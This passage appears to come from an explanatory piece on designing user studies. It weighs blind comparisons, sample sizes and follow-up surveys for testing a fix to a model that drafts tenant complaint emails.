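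Suppose the developer makes the model ask about earlier complaints before it chooses a tone. The blind check compares emails from the old and new versions, written for requests the developer didn't use to design the fix. It needs 263 comparisons from tenants writing for the first time and 263 from tenants whose landlords have ignored them. That is enough to detect a 60–40 preference in either group if people answer consistently.

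Users may also prefer an email that works less well. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI soon withdrew a model that had done well in an A/B test. It would help to ask some tenants a week later whether the landlord replied and whether they regretted anything in the email. The comparison also leaves out people who give up when the model asks its extra question. To include them, the developer can give the new version to a random half of users and compare how many in each half end up with an email they rate as usable.

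With only ten hours of participants' time, the developer could skip the controlled pairs. Twenty-nine dialogues would take 6.6 hours and would probably reveal any cause behind at least 10% of rejections. The remaining time would allow about 200 blind comparisons, enough to detect a preference of about 61 to 39 for the fix. The developer would know only roughly how common each cause was, but could still find a frequent one and test whether the fix worked.
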